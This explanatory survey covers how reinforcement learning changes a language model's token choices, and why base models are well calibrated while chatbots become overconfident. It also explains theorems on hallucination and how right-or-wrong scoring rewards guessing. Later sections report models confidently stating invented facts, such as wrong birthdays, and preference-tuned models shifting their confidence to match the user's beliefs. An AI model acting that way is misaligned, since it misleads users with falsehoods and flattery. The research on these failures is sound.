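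Midtraining can also give reinforcement learning a better starting point. With the same amount of computation, models midtrained on worked solutions with 11 to 14 operations before reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than models given reinforcement learning alone. Song and colleagues overlapped the stages when training a model with 124 million parameters. It solved more puzzles, both on the first attempt and within 16 attempts, than models trained one stage at a time with the same computing budget. Differences in midtraining may also be why Qwen models respond so readily to reinforcement learning. In other work that Zhang, Neubig and Yue cite, Llama models responded about as well after midtraining on structured reasoning.

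The limit of a real model's ability is harder to locate. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that locates it by sampling many answers to each problem, adds guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond that limit, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. This shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can extend what a base model solves within 256 attempts. But the teacher supplied information that the model didn't have, so the result resembles the gains from distillation and doesn't show what rewards can do by themselves.

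### The few tokens that make most of the difference

Zhang, Neubig and Yue showed when reward training extends an ability, but not what the trained model does differently as it writes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined this token by token in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They used GRPO to train a copy of Qwen3-4B, a base model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then changed how the base model generates text, without training it, and measured how much of this gain each change recovered.

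The first change was to sharpen the base model's distribution, which makes its likely answers even likelier. If reinforcement learning only did this, sharpening should work just as well. The method samples whole answers in proportion to their probability raised to the fourth power. If there were only two possible answers, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, they would come out at:

0.6⁴ / (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴) = 84% and 0.4⁴ / (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴) = 16%

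On the AIME problems, sharpening did no better than always choosing the most probable next token. It also made the model repeat itself more and leave more problems without a final answer. On the easier MATH-500, it recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain in three models. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to work partly through sharpening on easier problems, but sharpening doesn't explain its effect on hard ones.

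The second change combined the two models. At every position, the researchers compared the two models' most probable tokens. The base model sampled the next token as usual unless these differed, in which case the program inserted the trained model's token. These insertions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

All the combined answers started with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, so the researchers tested that word separately. They also tried inserting the base model's most probable token wherever the two models disagreed.

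| How the base model answers | Correct on a single attempt | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 10.0% | 0% |
| Starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Starting with "Alright", with its own top choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| With the trained model's top choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| The trained model itself | 19.3% | 100% |

The word "Alright" contains no mathematics, but it probably leads the base model into a style of text in which people reason carefully, since without it the model often starts calculating at once or continues the format of the prompt. This third of the gain looks like pure elicitation. The later choices contributed more, however, and the base model could not make most of them itself.

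These choices included more than reminders to check the work. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered its accuracy to 4.5%. Sometimes the word interrupted reasoning that was going well. In successful answers to problems that the base model had always failed, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. The researchers made all the replacements together, so some of these changes may have made no difference.

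The base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where it differs from the model trained with reinforcement learning. A simple classifier that used only information from the base model could locate most of the positions where reinforcement learning had changed the probabilities most. The base model is therefore often uncertain at these positions, but its probabilities don't identify which token to choose. A good choice depends on the problem and on the text generated so far, so a fixed rule can't replace it.

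The trained model's 4% share of the tokens also understates its contribution, because the base model would not have written most of these solutions alone. Each inserted token becomes part of the text that the base model continues, so a single change can redirect the rest of the solution. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly as many as the trained model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248.

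The combination also did well with many attempts:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Combination | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

As in the study by Yue and colleagues, the trained model lost its lead over the base model by 256 attempts. The combination kept almost all of the gain on single attempts and solved more problems at 256 than the trained model. Mixing whole answers from the two models, with 92% from the trained one, reached only 61.5%. The combination led the base model by 5.9 points, but with 120 problems this could be due to chance. The combination also uses more computation per attempt, since both models run at every token.

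Reward training had made the model's answers more alike. Across 16 answers to a problem, the base model averaged 15.6 different openings, the combination 9.7 and the trained model 3.2. A model that keeps starting the same way is likely to keep making the same mistakes, so extra attempts help it less. Zhang, Lu and colleagues did not prove that this lack of variety caused the lower pass@256. But their result weakens one inference from the earlier pass@k studies, because a trained model can make better decisions than its base model even when it solves no more problems in 256 attempts.

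The detailed tests used one 4-billion-parameter model, though the main replacement result also held on MATH-500 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and a small Llama model. Part of the gain may also come from the model learning to finish its answers, since the share of practice answers with no valid final answer fell from 41% at the start of reward training to 3% later.

### When a rare solution counts as a new ability

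These findings fit together if pretraining supplies the individual operations and reinforcement learning improves how a model selects and combines them. In the experiments with 100-million-parameter models, models that combined operations better could solve problems they had almost never solved before. In Qwen3-4B, better decisions at a few positions doubled the score. Whether this is called elicitation or learning depends largely on how often the base model must produce a solution to count as already having it.

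This matters most for long solutions, because small differences compound. Suppose that a proof depends on 200 decisions, and that a base model makes each one correctly 90% of the time. Training raises this to 99%:

base model: 0.9^200 = about 1 in 1.4 billion

trained model: 0.99^200 = about 13%

Every correct decision was already the base model's usual choice, so the training added little at the level of individual tokens. Yet the trained model would find the proof after about eight attempts on average, while the base model would need more attempts than anyone could run. In such a case, more reliable use of existing skills amounts to a new ability. For long proofs, pass@256 also can't distinguish a base model that lacks an essential idea from one that only makes too many slips, because both would score zero.

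The small experiments don't show which of these applies to the systems that now produce new mathematics. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used a checkpoint taken after 460 updates, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400. The gap in ability between GPT-4o and o3, despite their almost equal pretraining loss, suggests that later training can add a great deal. But OpenAI hasn't released o3's base model or its reward-training data, so outsiders can't tell how often the base model would have solved the same problems, or whether the training problems were just beyond what it could solve.

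A model that proves a theorem no one had proved before could not plausibly have memorised the answer. But the proof could still be a long combination of familiar steps, like the 20-operation problems in setting B, or it could include a method that the base model would almost never have tried. A company with access to both models could break the proof into short lemmas and have each model attempt every lemma thousands of times, with a program checking the proofs. If the base model proved every lemma at least occasionally, reinforcement learning had mainly made it better at choosing and connecting steps. Any lemma that only the trained model could prove would be worth examining for a new method.

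The threshold between 0.1% and 1% also needs a test outside synthetic problems. Olmo 3 is suitable because its training data and intermediate versions are public. Researchers could look for mathematical topics that are rare in those data, apply the same reward training to each, and measure how much prior exposure the model needs to improve.

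## Why the confidence of pretrained models matches their accuracy

The pretraining loss depends on the probability that the model gave to the actual text, so it is not very surprising that base models are often well calibrated. A reward for correct answers, by contrast, doesn't depend on how confident the model was. But the pretraining loss applies to tokens, while people want to know how far to trust an answer, which a model can phrase in many ways. It is harder to explain why training on tokens should make a model's confidence accurate for an answer, rather than just for one wording of it.

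### What Anthropic's researchers found in 2022

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and recorded the probability each model assigned to each letter. On BIG-Bench, MMLU and several other tests, the largest model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy. Calibration usually improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

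The question format mattered a lot. A model that writes out its answer divides its probability among paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so a low probability for one of them doesn't mean that the model is unsure. Lettered options avoid this problem because each answer is a single token. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

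The researchers also had the models write their own answers and then asked them whether a given answer was true. P(True) is the probability that a model gives to "true". Without examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, but with 20 examples it was reasonably accurate. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them helped on short questions.

Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. When the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The prediction rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the fine-tuning had not included such articles.

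These predictions might only reflect how hard a question is for any model. To check, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data, using trivia questions that only one of them could answer. Each model's average predicted chance of answering correctly was 46% to 48% on the questions that only it could answer, and 41% on the questions that only the other could. So the predictions contained only a little information about the particular model. They were well calibrated on trivia but often poorly calibrated on other kinds of task.

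### Why the loss favours accurate token probabilities

Suppose that a certain token comes next in 60% of similar contexts, and that the model gives it a probability of p. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the expected loss is:

expected loss = −0.6 × log p − 0.4 × log(1 − p)

If a token follows a given context 60% of the time, the expected pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives that token a probability of 60%. A probability of 50% or 70% gives a higher expected loss, so training pushes the model's probability towards the true frequency. The same applies to the letter that answers a multiple-choice question.

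Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much of this kind of error remains in finished models. They took 45 public base models and tried to lower the loss by adjusting the models' output probabilities, without using the text as input to the adjustment. The adjustments ranged from a single number that made all predictions more or less confident to a small neural network. On texts not used for fitting, none of them lowered the loss by more than 0.34%. The largest reductions were in very small models, while those for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 were about 0.02%.

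Good calibration on tokens doesn't require much knowledge. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model that ignored the text and always gave each token its overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated. Calibration on tokens also doesn't guarantee calibration on answers. The word "The" can begin a correct answer or a wrong one, so an accurate probability for "The" doesn't measure how likely either answer is.

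### Measuring confidence in a meaning

Researchers can handle paraphrases by asking a model the same question many times and grouping the answers that mean the same. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) did this with 50 answers per question in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They used another language model to extract the core of each trivia answer and identify which ones agreed, and a program to compare the final numbers or expressions in mathematics answers.

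The model's confidence is the share of its answers that fall in the largest group with the same meaning. If 35 of its 50 answers to "What is the capital of France?" mean Paris, whether written as "Paris" or "It's Paris", its confidence is 70%. To measure calibration, the researchers compare this share with how often the largest group's answer is correct.

The measure depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours a model's likely tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the first to 84%. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) criticise methods that fix the temperature in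 advance. They instead adjust it to improve calibration. This makes sense for producing useful confidence scores, but a temperature of 1 is the natural choice for explaining what pretraining does, since the loss applies to the unaltered probabilities.

Using the same 50 answers to pick the largest group and to measure its share also makes confidence look slightly too high. Suppose a model gives five answers equally often, so each has a true share of 20%. In a sample of 50, the largest group will contain about 14 answers, or 28%, by chance. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) describes a version that avoids this by picking the most common answer from one half of the sample and measuring its share in the other half.

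### How correcting overconfidence lowers the loss

The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues propose starts from a model that is miscalibrated about meanings. On questions where its largest group has a share of 70%, this model is right only 60% of the time. It could make every answer in the largest group less likely and every other answer more likely, so that the shares become 60% and 40%. The part of the loss that depends on which group the correct answer belongs to would then change as follows:

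at 70%: −0.6 × log 0.7 − 0.4 × log 0.3 = 0.696 nats

at 60%: −0.6 × log 0.6 − 0.4 × log 0.4 = 0.673 nats

The rest of the loss depends on how the answer is phrased, and it stays the same because the correction changes the probability of every phrasing within a group by the same factor. The correction therefore lowers the loss by 0.023 nats per question without any new knowledge. The argument is that pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement, so a well-trained base model should not be overconfident in this way.

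One of their theorems makes the link between calibration and loss exact. Let c be the share of the largest group, z any possible answer, and y the answer in the data. A correction rule τ assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence, and changes the model's probabilities like this:

corrected p(z) = p(z) × e^τ(c) / Z, if z is in the largest group

corrected p(z) = p(z) / Z, otherwise

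Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, τ(0.7) is −0.44, which multiplies the share of the largest group by 0.64 before the division by Z. The theorem then reads:

the model is calibrated ⇔ average of −log p(y) ≤ average of −log(corrected p(y)), for every rule τ

A model is perfectly calibrated about meanings exactly when no correction based only on its confidence can lower its average loss. For a very small correction, the change in the loss is the average of τ(c) × (confidence − accuracy), where τ(c) is the correction at confidence c. If confidence and accuracy differ at any level, some small correction makes this average negative and so lowers the loss. If they are equal at every level, small corrections have no effect, and because of the loss function's shape, larger ones don't lower the loss either. The theorem holds for any way of grouping answers,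 not only by meaning.

Correcting a calibration error lowers the loss much less when the error is small. Closing a gap of one percentage point lowers it by about 0.0002 nats, a hundredth as much as closing a gap of ten points. Because training gains so little from removing such small errors, the theory predicts good but not perfect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for models that are only nearly calibrated.

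### Why the model has to foresee its answer

A language model can't correct the probability of a whole answer directly, because it produces one token at a time. It has to adjust its first token before it has given any answer. In this invented example, the model starts its answer to the question about France in one of three ways, and 70% of its answers amount to Paris:

| First token | Original probability | Chance that the answer will be Paris | Factor | Corrected probability |
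|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 50% | 100% | 0.64 | 43% |
| The | 30% | 67% | 0.76 | 30% |
| Rome | 20% | 0% | 1 | 27% |

The factor for each token is 1 + (e^τ − 1) × g, where g is the chance in the third column, and the program that computes the probabilities then rescales them to add up to 100%. After "The", the model also has to lower the chance of Paris from 67% to 56%. The overall share of Paris is then exactly 60%.

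To do this, the model must accurately estimate how likely it is to end up with its most common answer, both before it starts and after each token. It doesn't need to judge whether that answer is right. This seems easy for a question about a capital city, but it is much harder if the answer depends on a long calculation that the model has yet to write out.

The whole explanation has three steps, and they are not equally secure:

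| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| If a model can foresee the distribution of its own answers, it can easily learn these corrections | Partly proved: a small added circuit could make them, but the proof doesn't cover learning |
| A base model has already made every easily learned correction that would lower its loss | Assumed, with a proof of a similar but weaker claim for other networks |
| If no such correction would lower the loss, the model is calibrated | Proved |

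The assumption in the middle requires only that training has not overlooked simple improvements, not that the model is the best possible predictor. The small reductions in loss that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found support it at the token level, but their test could easily miss miscalibration in answers. If one token in a thousand decides an answer, and the model is overconfident by ten percentage points on all of those, correcting this would reduce a typical loss of 2 nats per token by only about 0.001%.

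The argument also depends on the assumption holding for each kind of question separately, because a model could be overconfident about trivia and underconfident about arithmetic and still look calibrated on average. Nakkiran and colleagues think that training corrects such errors too, as long as the questions resemble a reasonable share of the pretraining text and the model can tell the kinds of question apart.

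They use the same reasoning to explain why image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident. Developers of classifiers mostly care about how many images the network gets right, and often continue training after the loss on new images has started to rise. Developers of language models watch the loss and usually stop before it starts to rise.

### Testing the prediction on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Five examples in each prompt led the model to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics, a chain of thought. The full-sentence examples varied in structure so that the model would phrase the same answer in different ways.

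Almost all the base models, including models with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. Chains of thought and some kinds of post-training often spoiled the calibration, as the theory allows. The factual questions in SimpleQA were chosen because they were hard for OpenAI's models. A model that gets most questions wrong is calibrated only if it spreads its answers over many groups instead of repeating one mistake. The base models did this even though nobody had trained them to express doubt.

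The researchers also tested whether calibration correlates with a model's ability to predict its own answers. They added a small adapter, a set of extra parameters trained while the original ones stay fixed, to five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each grade-school problem from GSM8K, the adapter learned to predict the distribution of the model's 50 final answers from the question alone. This training didn't use the correct solutions, because the adapter had to match the model's answers even when they were wrong.

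They then compared the adapter's error on 2,000 new questions with the original model's calibration error, for five model sizes and three styles of answer. Models whose answers were easy to predict were well calibrated. All five sizes were hard to predict and poorly calibrated when they used a chain of thought, and so was the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. That last result is an exception to the rule that size doesn't matter, but the theory predicts it.

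This is a good test because it could have failed. But it covers only 15 cases from one model family and one set of problems, and most of the poorly calibrated ones are chains of thought, which differ from direct answers in other ways, such as length. It would be more convincing to find direct questions of similar length that differ in how well the model can predict its answers, and show that calibration differs in the same way.

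### Whether larger models are better calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues found no relation between a base model's calibration when it answered directly and its accuracy, which they used as a stand-in for scale. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated. Both results can be right because they concern different measures, but later work suggests that the effect of size is also less regular than it looked in 2022.

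Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared a smaller and a larger base model from each of three families on MMLU. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, for three ways of measuring confidence:

| Base model | Probability of the letter | P(True) | Percentage written by the model |
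|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.6 | 19.1 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 5.7 | 2.7 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 4.3 | 16.4 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 4.0 | 13.3 | 40.4 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 6.2 | 2.1 | 45.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 10.3 | 4.3 | 52.1 |

When the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the answer letter, larger Llama and Qwen models were slightly better calibrated than smaller ones, but the larger Gemma model was worse. When they used P(True), calibration improved greatly with size in Llama and got slightly worse in Gemma. On ordinary text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the gap between confidence and accuracy for the most likely next token was below two percentage points in every Pythia and Qwen model they tested, so small models had little room to improve. In Qwen2.5, the gap fell by about 0.7 points between 0.5 and 14 billion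 parameters, with no clear change after that.

The written percentages were poorly calibrated in all six models. This doesn't contradict the theory, which is about the probabilities a model assigns to answers. The loss trains a base model to write "90%" where a person would have written it, and a person's stated confidence need not match the model's accuracy.

Larger models can also seem better calibrated just because they are more accurate. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the typical confidence that models stated in words was between 80% and 100% at every size. Larger models were better calibrated only because their accuracy was closer to that level. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) removed the differences in accuracy by using only questions on which three models of different sizes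 agreed, so that all three were right 54% of the time. The larger models then had worse Brier scores. This is weak evidence, because there were only three models and most of the questions were very easy or very hard.

The theory does not yet explain why small models were poorly calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions in 2022. A likely reason is that they had not learned to predict this kind of text well, in which case the assumption about easy improvements would not hold for it. Adding a few examples to the prompt improved calibration, which fits this explanation. The problem can't have been foreseeing the answer, because the answer was a single letter. Training small models on data with different shares of lettered questions would directly test whether poor prediction of such text was the cause.

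### Other measures of a base model's confidence

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for correcting overconfident chatbots, partly replicates this result. When answering trivia questions in their own words, base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2 families were better calibrated than their post-trained versions. The researchers measured confidence by the average probability of the tokens in an answer, so the result does not depend on sampling and grouping answers.

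The base models then scored answers that the post-trained versions had written. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 to 11 percentage points on the same trivia questions and 16 to 32 points on three other sets of factual questions.

This is a reason not to assume that a base model can reliably judge any answer, but it isn't strong evidence against the theory. The answers came from a different model, and the average token probability can be high even when the model gives a low probability to the word that answers the question. If a model gives 95% to each of the first five words of "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and 40% to the last one, the average is 86%. Repeating the test with the base models' own answers, and with the share of the largest group as the measure, would show whether these other questions are a real exception.

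### Calibrated to text rather than to truth

The pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts what people wrote. If 80% of the texts that answer a certain question give the same wrong answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer 80% of the time. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't separate the truth from what people say. For most trivia and school mathematics the difference is small, because the usual written answer is correct.

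Nakkiran and colleagues did not test their models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. They say that poor calibration there would be consistent with their theory, because the questions differ from the pretraining data in a way that matters to the theory. Yet the largest model in a 2022 study was well calibrated on TruthfulQA when it could see the lettered options. Perhaps the options made the text look like an exam, where the answer marked correct is usually true. If so, a base model's confidence depends partly on what kind of document the question seems to come from.

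## Why confidence becomes unreliable after further training

A base model often loses its good calibration when it is trained to be a chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's calibration on part of the multiple-choice exam MMLU before and after this post-training. The average gap between the probabilities of the answer letters and their accuracy rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. Yet the model also repeated fewer common misconceptions after post-training, which greatly improved its score on TruthfulQA.

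### Which training methods preserve calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues proposed that base models become calibrated because they are trained on the next-token loss, which a model can lower by correcting any simple overconfidence. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss, so it can preserve calibration. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning have other objectives, so the theory doesn't predict whether models trained in these ways will be well calibrated.

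Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example responses, and one fine-tuned and then trained with direct preference optimization. The last was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Many of the other post-trained models they tested were also poorly calibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

The three versions also differed in their training data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment that trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with each of three methods. Earlier reinforcement learning had harmed the model's calibration. Supervised fine-tuning restored it, but more reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization did not. The additional reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only because the model got more answers right.

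A small calculation shows why a reward for correct answers leads to overconfidence. Suppose that on some type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and that the model can't tell which case it faces. It could give the two answers in those proportions or always give A:

A 60% of the time, B 40%: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% correct

always A: 60% correct

If A is the correct answer 60% of the time and B is correct otherwise, the reward favours always giving A. Researchers who measure confidence by sampling many answers would then find 100% confidence and 60% accuracy. Next-token training would strongly discourage this, because a model that gives B no probability has an infinite loss whenever B is the correct answer.

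### How a chain of thought can make a model underconfident

Nakkiran and colleagues also predicted that chains of thought could harm calibration, even in base models, because a model usually can't predict its answer to a hard problem before working through the steps. In their tests on math problems, writing out the steps made base models underconfident.

In these cases the most common answer was almost always right, but only a small majority of the samples, or sometimes only a plurality, agreed on it. Suppose a problem takes eight steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It reaches the correct answer in 0.95^8, or 66%, of its attempts. If its errors lead to many different wrong answers, about 33 of 50 samples will agree on the right answer and the other 17 will be scattered. Across a set of such problems, the most common answer is right nearly every time, although on average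 only 66% of the samples give it.

The 66% confidence is accurate for a single attempt and too low only for the answer that wins the vote. The model could lower its loss by making the winning answer more common, but that would require identifying the answer before doing the calculation.

Post-trained models that wrote out their steps were also underconfident on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, but they were overconfident on harder competition problems. Perhaps many of their chains of reasoning on the harder problems contained the same mistake, so a large majority ended in the same wrong answer.

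### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

A model can also decline to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Even a guess with a 1% chance is better than silence. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same 60% guess earns:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

With a penalty of L points, a guess is worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L).

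| Penalty for a wrong answer | Chance above which guessing pays | Average score of a 60% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this reasoning to explain why chatbots state plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. They asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They argue that pretraining creates the tendency to make up such answers, and that later training fails to remove it because most tests reward guessing.

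### Facts that appear only once

The argument about pretraining extends a theorem from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). A large collection of posts, each reporting what somebody had for lunch, illustrates the theorem. If you remove one post at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the collection is the share of posts whose fact appears exactly once. A new post has about the same chance of containing an unseen fact. If that share is one half, a good predictor should give about half of its probability to lunches that aren't in the collection. But it can't distinguish the ones that happened from the ones that didn't, and the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones, so about half of the lunch reports it generates will be false.

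With n training documents, the theorem gives this limit, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The theorem assumes that the training documents are independent and free of errors, that each contains at most one such fact, and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the rest. The facts must also be arbitrary, with no rule connecting them, so the limit doesn't apply to arithmetic. It also doesn't predict that models will make up facts that appear repeatedly in the data, such as the titles of published articles, yet invented references have been a prominent problem.

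"Calibration" here compares how often the model generates a statement with how often such statements occur in natural text. A model can be calibrated in this sense and have accurate confidence in its answers, yet still state falsehoods. For example, if it spreads its guesses about an unknown birthday evenly over the year, it accurately gives each date a probability of about 0.3%. The falsehood arises when the program samples one of those dates and the model presents it as a fact.

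Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and to models that can say "I don't know". They turn a base model into a judge that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They then consider how this judge would do on a test in which half the statements are valid and the other half are random errors:

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

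V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of incorrect ones, and δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training data give to the statements the judge accepts. If the judge is wrong about 10% of statements, the model's error rate is at least 20% minus V/E and δ. For birthdays, V/E is small because each person has 364 wrong dates. Pretraining should make δ small too, since otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss, as in the theorem linking calibration and loss.

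If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get roughly 20% or more wrong. This limit is weaker with fewer examples, because the full theorem subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of examples. That is 12 percentage points with a million examples, but only half a point with a billion. The theorem also assumes that every possible answer is equally likely in advance and that there is only one way to write it.

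The comparison with judging also covers other kinds of error. For example, a model may represent a pattern poorly even if the data contain it. DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues suspect that invented references also come from poor representation, since a network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

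*Innovation* (2026), which builds on Kalai and Vempala's framework, points out that the framework has no independent notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact if it can occur in the kind of documents the model trained on. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates when it says something true that Wikipedia doesn't contain.

The theorems also don't show that chatbots must make up facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* emphasises that a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. A program that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never state a falsehood. The theorems don't apply to such a program because it would predict ordinary text very badly. Kalai and Vempala suggest that reducing GPT-4's hallucinations also made it less calibrated, but they note that the plots show results from a multiple-choice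 test, which measures a different kind of calibration. A model could decline every question it was unsure about and still have accurate confidence in the answers it did give, so the theorems don't explain why post-trained models become overconfident.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth sometimes gave partial credit. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple way of reducing false answers. A model answers each question twice and declines if the two answers disagree. The researchers tested this check on the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA, first with the usual scoring and then with the scoring rule stated in each question.

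| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Score with a penalty of 1 | The same, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Every model gave fewer wrong answers with the check, but a developer who judged it only by accuracy would have rejected it. The check improved every score when the question stated a penalty and allowed the model to decline.

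With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but still answered many questions they were too likely to get wrong. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may adjust better.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a more reliable system look worse, but not how much these scores contributed to the models' tendency to guess. A test affects a model only through the decisions of its developers, who can use other rewards in training. Kalai and colleagues themselves report that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, although most tests still reward guessing. They also acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a chatbot something.

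Confidence also becomes unreliable for reasons other than scoring. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer. Preference tuning can also teach a model to adjust its confidence to match the user's beliefs.

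### Rewarding accurate confidence

If the reward is part of the problem, developers can change it. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) describes an early attempt to include stated confidence in the reward used for preference tuning. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this for reasoning models. Their model writes an answer and then its confidence, q, as a number from 0 to 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

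reward = c − (q − c)²

The part after the minus sign is the Brier score. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward depends on the stated confidence:

100% confidence: 0.6 − 0.40 = 0.20

60% confidence: 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36

0% confidence: 0.6 − 0.60 = 0

The model always gets the highest average reward by stating the true chance, p, that its answer is right. That average is p², which grows with p, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty doesn't guarantee this, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right and an accurate confidence gets −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0.

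Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on questions that require facts from several paragraphs and sometimes left out the necessary paragraphs. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets of questions. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error |
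|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

Training with the ordinary reward improved the model's answers and reduced its calibration error on similar questions from 53 points to 37. But the model still got 37% of those questions wrong, so this calibration error is what we would expect if it stated nearly 100% confidence every time. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

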